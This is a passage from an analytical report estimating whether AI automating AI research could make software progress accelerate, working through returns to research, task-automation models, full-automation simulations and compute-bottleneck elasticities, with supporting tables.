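The three factors are the return to research, how strongly effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. The earlier formula is the special case in which φψ equals 1. A large factor can make up for a small one, but the loop stops if any factor falls to zero.

The condition uses a value of r estimated from years when people did nearly all the research. It therefore assumes that people, AI systems and computation combine into one quantity of effort, and that AI effort has the same diminishing returns as human effort. The apple-picking model describes one way this could be false.

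### The 15% threshold

Capability is again measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one ECI point is one log point of capability. The slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training computation gives ψ, which is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because A and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Acceleration then requires 1 × φ × 6.5 to exceed 1, so φ must be above about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

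With a slope of 6.5, doubling A adds about 4.5 ECI points. At the threshold of 15% a point, those points double research effort, which is just enough to offset the rising difficulty when r is 1.

Nobody has measured φ directly, so it can only be estimated roughly for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

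The fourfold figure is very weak evidence. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points. The figure also covers only people's work, whereas φ concerns all research effort, including computation. If researchers have a weight of one third in total effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises effort by only about 60%.

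The table shows how much this matters. The lower uplifts come from METR's survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Rise in effort per point | r × φ × ψ if r is 1 | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all research effort | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Twofold, for all research effort | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Fourfold, for researchers only | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
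| 1.4-fold, for all research effort | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

All four products are below 1, but the first row's is too close to 1 to be decisive. Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold yearly efficiency gains gave an r of 2.0 even when effort included computation, which would be enough for acceleration. The 9% per point is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think φ is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

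The value of ψ could be wrong too. Newer models usually have both more computation and better methods, so some of the gains attributed to computation in a comparison across models may have come from the methods. In that case 6.5 is too high and the threshold is above 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate φ from spending. If a company divides its research budget well, φ equals the share of the budget spent on running AI for research, multiplied by how much a gain in capability is worth in extra copies of the AI. Older research suggests that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the threshold, AI labour would have to account for between half and all of research spending. Companies do not publish this share, and the 15% to 30% estimate combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. A randomised trial that gave some researchers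 a newer model and others an older one would be a more direct test.

### Cheaper AI and more automatable work

Any model with a single measure of research effort allows quantity to replace quality. Tadepalli objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only some.

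Progress in this model has two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computation on the tasks it can do, so it determines the amount of AI labour on fixed hardware. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole project. The table applies Tadepalli's formula with his central value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, and sets output to 1 when people work without AI.

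| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if AI labour is 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by only about a third, because people still have to do the other half. Making AI capable of more tasks without adding AI labour also has a limited effect, because the same computation has to cover more tasks. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, output can never exceed 11, however many tasks AI can do.

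In the long run, research output rises with A at the slower of two rates, which replaces φψ in the product condition. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each part, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 from his pooled data.

To estimate the capability return, he assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. From the tasks that METR timed, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 1.93 log points a year, and he attributes 46% of this to software. The calculation is

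1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86)

where 1.31 describes the distribution of task lengths, 0.86 is the yearly growth of research effort, and 0.39 reflects how strongly tasks hold one another back. With unrounded inputs the result is 3.45.

That return looks comfortably above 1, but two of the inputs are little more than guesses. Only 15 of METR's timed tasks take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5. If we include tasks of one to four hours in the fit, 1.31 falls to 0.52 and the return falls to about 1.4. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, 0.39 rises to 1 and the return again falls to about 1.4. With both changes, the return is about 0.5. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how automated each one is. This data could replace much of the guesswork, but Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only aggregate results.

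Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and he considers the data too noisy, and too dependent on past conditions, to support a precise probability. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Progress accelerated in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

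The model leaves out one way AI could speed up progress. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task, and the gain would mostly not show up in data on the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

### Several loops at once

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can improve separately, but a model in which both depend on a single A makes them improve together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, gives a condition for explosive growth when several quantities feed into one another. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate stocks.

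The condition uses a matrix of elasticities. Each entry shows how much 1% more of one stock raises the rate at which that stock or another improves. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which plays the role of p for the whole network, is above 1.

For example, suppose that 1% more of either stock raises its own rate of improvement by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. Each would slow down if the other stayed constant. But if both rise by 1%, both rates of improvement rise by 1.1%. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so they accelerate together. If cheaper inference stopped helping research on training, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.8. Estimating one loop at a time can therefore miss an acceleration that depends on several loops.

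Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the inference loop is currently strong. They point to METR's speedrun experiment, in which extra spending on AI agents soon brought little further progress.

The same condition can include money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computation, which makes AI more capable. For example, suppose that r is 1, φ is 9% per ECI point, and each point also raises a company's budget by 5%, a figure invented for this example because there is little evidence on it. The research loop then contributes 0.56 to the condition, extra training computation contributes 0.33, and extra computation for research contributes 0.22 if it has a weight of two thirds in research effort. The total is 1.11, so progress accelerates, although the research loop is too weak to cause this by itself. This would not be a software intelligence explosion, because it needs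 more hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### A simulation that starts from full automation

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought start from the point where AI can do all AI research, rather than asking whether today's feedback is strong enough. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher and works 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while the amount of computation stays constant.

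In the simulation, software progress first speeds up by a factor drawn from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden base the range partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of about tenfold or 28-fold, depending on how the question was framed. A simple calculation from Jones's equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

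Whether progress accelerates after the jump depends on r, and their estimate of r gives about a 60% chance that it does. With their median assumptions, p is 1.05, and each doubling of software initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

The simulation then compares software progress with the recent pace of overall AI progress. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, software alone must make six years of progress at its recent pace to match three years of overall progress. They also ran one variant in which developers use some of the gains to shorten training runs, which would otherwise limit the pace of progress, and another in which automation happens gradually.

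| Progress within a single year | Main model | Shorter training runs | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 19% | 32% |

The first row depends less on p than it might seem. If software progress speeds up more than sixfold and stays at that speed, three years of overall progress happen in one. About 60% of the assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above six, so the chance of three years' progress in one is close to what that speed-up would give by itself. Ten years' progress in one requires a very large initial speed-up or a long period of acceleration.

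Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. But it does show that the jump in research labour from full automation can make progress much faster for a year or more, even if the exponent p is below 1.

### How far software can improve

If there is a limit to how good software can get, r can't stay above 1 forever. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of improvement, reaching zero at the limit. Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the orders of magnitude to the limit, where r₀ is the starting value of r. That is one sixth of the way for their central value of 1.2 and almost three quarters for 3.6, the top of their range.

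Their central estimate puts the limit eleven orders of magnitude away. With an r of 1.2, acceleration would therefore end after less than two orders of magnitude. If we count the eleven orders of magnitude as 37 doublings, progress would by then be only about 12% faster than just after the initial jump. In the median case, then, growth after the jump is close to exponential at first, followed by a long slowdown.

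To estimate the limit, they first compare AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, whereas a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, with a range of 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold. They then guess how much more efficient than human learning AI training could become.

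| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining and extending the best human traits | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 |

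Multiplied together, these come to about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which makes 6 to 16 in total. The MIT team's retraining experiments showed that overlap is a serious concern. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains this large would far exceed anything in the historical record.

Some parts of the software have much closer limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. AI may be especially good at such work because the results are easy to check, so progress could accelerate briefly until those gains ran out.

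Ord adds that progress may stop well short of the best possible intelligence. The limit could come from silicon chips, neural networks as a method, a lack of training data in some fields, or weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

He also describes a limit on speed, set by the shortest possible generation time. In his account, growth is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once they can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as software approaches its limit. The exponent p is above 1 only while growth is accelerating, and measuring it during that period would do little to help predict how long the acceleration will last.

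Generation times can shrink forever without producing a singularity. If successive trips around the feedback loop take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date no matter how much each trip improves it.

### Acceleration so far

AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024, judging by the capability index behind the ECI and by METR's time horizons. But AI doing AI research is an unlikely cause. Cunningham and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a productivity gain even in early 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Reasoning models and larger budgets are more plausible explanations.

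Since then, AI's part in research has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computation used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

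These figures describe the use of AI or its performance on particular tasks, not how much faster A is growing as a result. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research, and a 100-fold rise in computation for coding may have started from a very small amount. The figures suggest that φ is no longer close to zero, but they don't show that it has reached the threshold.

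Steady progress in the ECI or in A over the next year would not settle the matter either. If A and effort both grow steadily, we can estimate r, but not how strongly effort would respond to better AI, because people and hardware have supplied most of the growth in effort so far.

The early data could be misleading, as a simple example shows. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25. Suppose also that the number of human researchers is constant, AI labour grows in proportion to A, and the two kinds of labour are interchangeable. A 1% rise in A then raises total effort by 1% times AI's share of the effort.

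| AI's share of research effort | A, relative to the start | p at that point | Relative growth rate of A, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.63 | 100% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.70 | 58% |
| 50% | 19 | 0.85 | 42% |
| 80% | 76 | 1.00 | 39% |
| 95% | 361 | 1.08 | 41% |
| 99% | 1,881 | 1.10 | 48% |

Growth slows by more than 60% before it begins to speed up, and p stays below 1 until A has risen 76-fold. Anyone who measured the exponent before then would find it below 1 and might wrongly conclude that it would stay there. In reality, the number of researchers and the amount of hardware have also been growing, which could hide the initial slowdown and make progress look steady throughout.

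Faster growth in effort also takes time to raise the growth rate of A. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, A and effort both triple each year, and AI then raises the growth rate of effort by half. According to Jones's equation, the growth rate of A takes about 13 months to get halfway to its new steady value. The surge in coding inference that OpenAI reported began only in early 2026, so most of its effect on the growth of A may not be visible yet.

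Benchmarks might also miss an acceleration in A because AI's broad abilities may not accelerate with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful elsewhere. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so A can accelerate even if broad abilities respond less and less to better algorithms. If that response falls by 0.2% with each 1% rise in A, for instance, p has to be above 1.2 for broad abilities to accelerate, compared with 1 for A.

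A clear acceleration would be easier to interpret, but only if someone had also measured the inputs. Progress that speeds up because a company has bought more chips or hired more people doesn't show that p is above 1. Even acceleration that comes entirely from AI research could be milder than the power law predicts. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rising from 10% to 20% and then to 30%. If that pattern continued, A would grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date.

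## Whether fixed computing power for experiments stops the feedback

In the formula p = 1 − β + λ, research effort is a single quantity that AI can supply in any amount. But researchers have to test new training methods, and tests use computation. On fixed hardware, AI labour could grow a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stays the same. Tadepalli's model includes only the computation that runs the AI researchers, so his 49% does not allow for a shortage of experiments.

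How much a shortage of compute matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If the price of compute halves, a company with σ = 0.7 buys about 62% more of it per researcher and spends a smaller share of its budget on it. With σ = 2, it buys four times as much per researcher and spends a larger share. At σ = 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

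The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function combines the two inputs on the assumption that σ never changes:

R = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, from people and AI together, both relative to their starting levels. As in Ho and Whitfill's weighted sum, w is the weight of compute. A 1% rise in labour raises research effort by s%, where

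s = (1 − w)·L^ρ / [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]

If AI supplies all the labour, and in proportion to A, the total exponent is p = 1 − β + λs. Progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1.

With σ above 1, s rises towards 1 as labour grows, and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as labour grows, s falls towards zero, and the exponent p falls towards the fixed-effort exponent, 1 − β. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive equivalent conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider an explosion with σ below 1 fairly implausible. It would require a fixed-effort exponent above 1, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

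At σ = 1 the function becomes K^w·L^(1−w), and s always equals 1 − w. Ho and Whitfill put w at about two thirds, so r has to be above 3. Multiplying by s reduces their r of 0.96, estimated from OpenAI's staff and compute, to an effective 0.32, and reduces even the r of 2.0 from Anson Ho's tenfold yearly gain to 0.67. These figures assume that doubling A only doubles the number of AI researchers. If doubling A also makes them more capable, so that it has the same effect as two doublings of labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, r only has to be above 1.5.

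### The ceiling on research effort

If compute is fixed and σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed w^(1/ρ) times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines a version of this argument from Epoch AI. It uses Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, or ρ = −0.4. If labour and compute have equal weights, w is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

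The table shows research effort for this case and for a milder one, along with the r that acceleration requires at each point.

| Labour, relative to the start | Effort, ρ = −0.4 | r needed | Effort, ρ = −0.2 | r needed | Effort, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 17 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 32 |
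| Unlimited | 5.7 | none is enough | 32 | none is enough | unlimited |

At σ = 1, the required r stays at 2. In the other two cases, it rises long before effort gets near the ceiling, so acceleration can end while extra labour still speeds up progress.

Duplication reduces the gain further. With λ = 0.5, a 5.7-fold rise in effort raises the rate of improvement only 2.4-fold. The gain is also temporary, because relative growth is proportional to R^λ·A^(−β) and drops below its starting rate once A has risen by more than a factor of 5.7^r. If r is 1, that happens after a 5.7-fold improvement, however many AI researchers there are. This would explain Epoch AI's claim that the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure where that figure came from.

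### What AI companies' spending suggests

A value of σ from factories may not apply to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated one from AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

and σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute they used rental rates for AI chips, adjusted for the chips' speed.

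They then repeated the analysis with a different input. If larger models require larger tests, what matters is not total research compute but the number of experiments near frontier scale:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x reflects how far researchers can shrink a test and still trust the result. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. The table gives σ for both versions, with standard errors in brackets.

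| Data or method | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The first main estimate suggests that researchers can easily replace compute, and the second suggests that they can hardly replace experiments at all. A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both. Suppose that wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and both the largest training run and research compute per employee grow tenfold. If we measure research compute in units of computation, its price has halved and its use per employee has risen tenfold, so σ is ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3. If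 we instead count near-frontier experiments, each costs five times as much as before but the number per employee hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

A negative σ is impossible in this model, because it would mean that companies shift towards whichever input has become relatively more expensive. The main estimate of −0.10 is well within sampling error of zero, so companies may need researchers and experiments in nearly fixed proportions. But a negative estimate can also come from bad data or a wrong equation, and the estimate of −0.77 for recent years makes this more of a concern.

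The data may also be unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so experiments per employee can change only when headcount does. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Both estimates of σ could be wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed over time. If it has stayed the same, using the wrong ratio would affect only the constant in the regression.

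If the version using total compute were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but it changes σ completely. This counts against that version without showing that the second is right. The total-compute estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89. With equal weights, though, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting level, so the limit might not matter for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

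### Cheaper experiments and smaller ones

Davidson argues that better algorithms relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Effective experiment compute then grows in proportion to A, as AI labour does. If both inputs to the CES function double, research effort doubles at any value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

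Efficiency gains apply to the final training run as well as to experiments. If a company uses them to train a more capable model, it may have to test its ideas on more capable models too. The gains then cancel out, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. A company could keep the gains from cancelling out by holding its models at the same capability and using every gain to run more copies, which would give it more AI researchers but not better ones.

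Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed down. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress did not slow. This is a good argument against strictly fixed proportions but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The leading companies' share of the world's compute may also have grown, in which case the number of near-frontier experiments they could run fell more slowly.

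His other answer is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already do this from very small scales, as with scaling laws, and that further research could plausibly improve the methods. But a one-off improvement is not enough. If researchers learn to rely on tests at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth, they get a single tenfold increase in the number they can run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x does not affect the conditions for an explosion. For the number of experiments to keep up with AI labour, x has to grow as fast as A, so after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, tests would have to be a thousand times smaller relative to the final run.

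Small tests are also least reliable for methods that help only at large scale, and the MIT team found that such methods account for most of the measured efficiency gain. Someone eventually has to try these methods in a large run, and a frontier training run can take three months or more. AI researchers might get better at predicting what will work at scale, but they would need results from large runs to check their predictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

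### Doubts about the estimates from manufacturing

Davidson also thinks that estimates from the wider economy exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates typically put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such improvements. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

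He also points out that the economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The CES function has never been tested over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5.7, though the true ceiling could be higher or lower. It is an equally good reason to distrust a σ above 1 estimated from AI companies.

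Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms can't use extra labour well at first, but later invent production methods that suit it. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. However, they could only choose among methods that work with their existing hardware, and finding out which succeed may itself take experiments.

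The economic estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Better researchers could therefore raise the ceiling by getting more information out of each experiment. But this is a guess from a small survey about a change within the human range, and even an excellent researcher may have to run two promising methods to tell which works better.

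The CES function gives another reason to doubt a σ of 0.7 for total compute. It is symmetric, so extra compute also raises output only up to a limit if labour doesn't grow enough with it. Experiment compute has grown faster than staff, which at this σ should have made compute less valuable relative to researchers and reduced its share of research budgets. Yet OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024. This objection largely disappears if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because each one needs more compute as training runs grow.

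Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, he argues, the bottleneck makes little difference until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. This is roughly true at first for the level of research effort, but the condition for acceleration tightens sooner. At ρ = −0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the r required for acceleration from 2 to 3.5. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

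### Why small trials would not settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising research teams' labour as well as their computing budgets, perhaps using AI instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Managers' answers about doubling an input would show the current weights of labour and compute, but very little about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises research effort by 38% if σ is 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), by 41% if σ is 1, and by 47% if σ is 2.58. No manager could reliably tell these increases apart. With a hundred times the labour, effort would rise 3.9-fold, tenfold or about 35-fold, respectively. An informative trial would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to compute by a very large factor, for example by giving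 some teams far more AI labour, or far less compute, than others.
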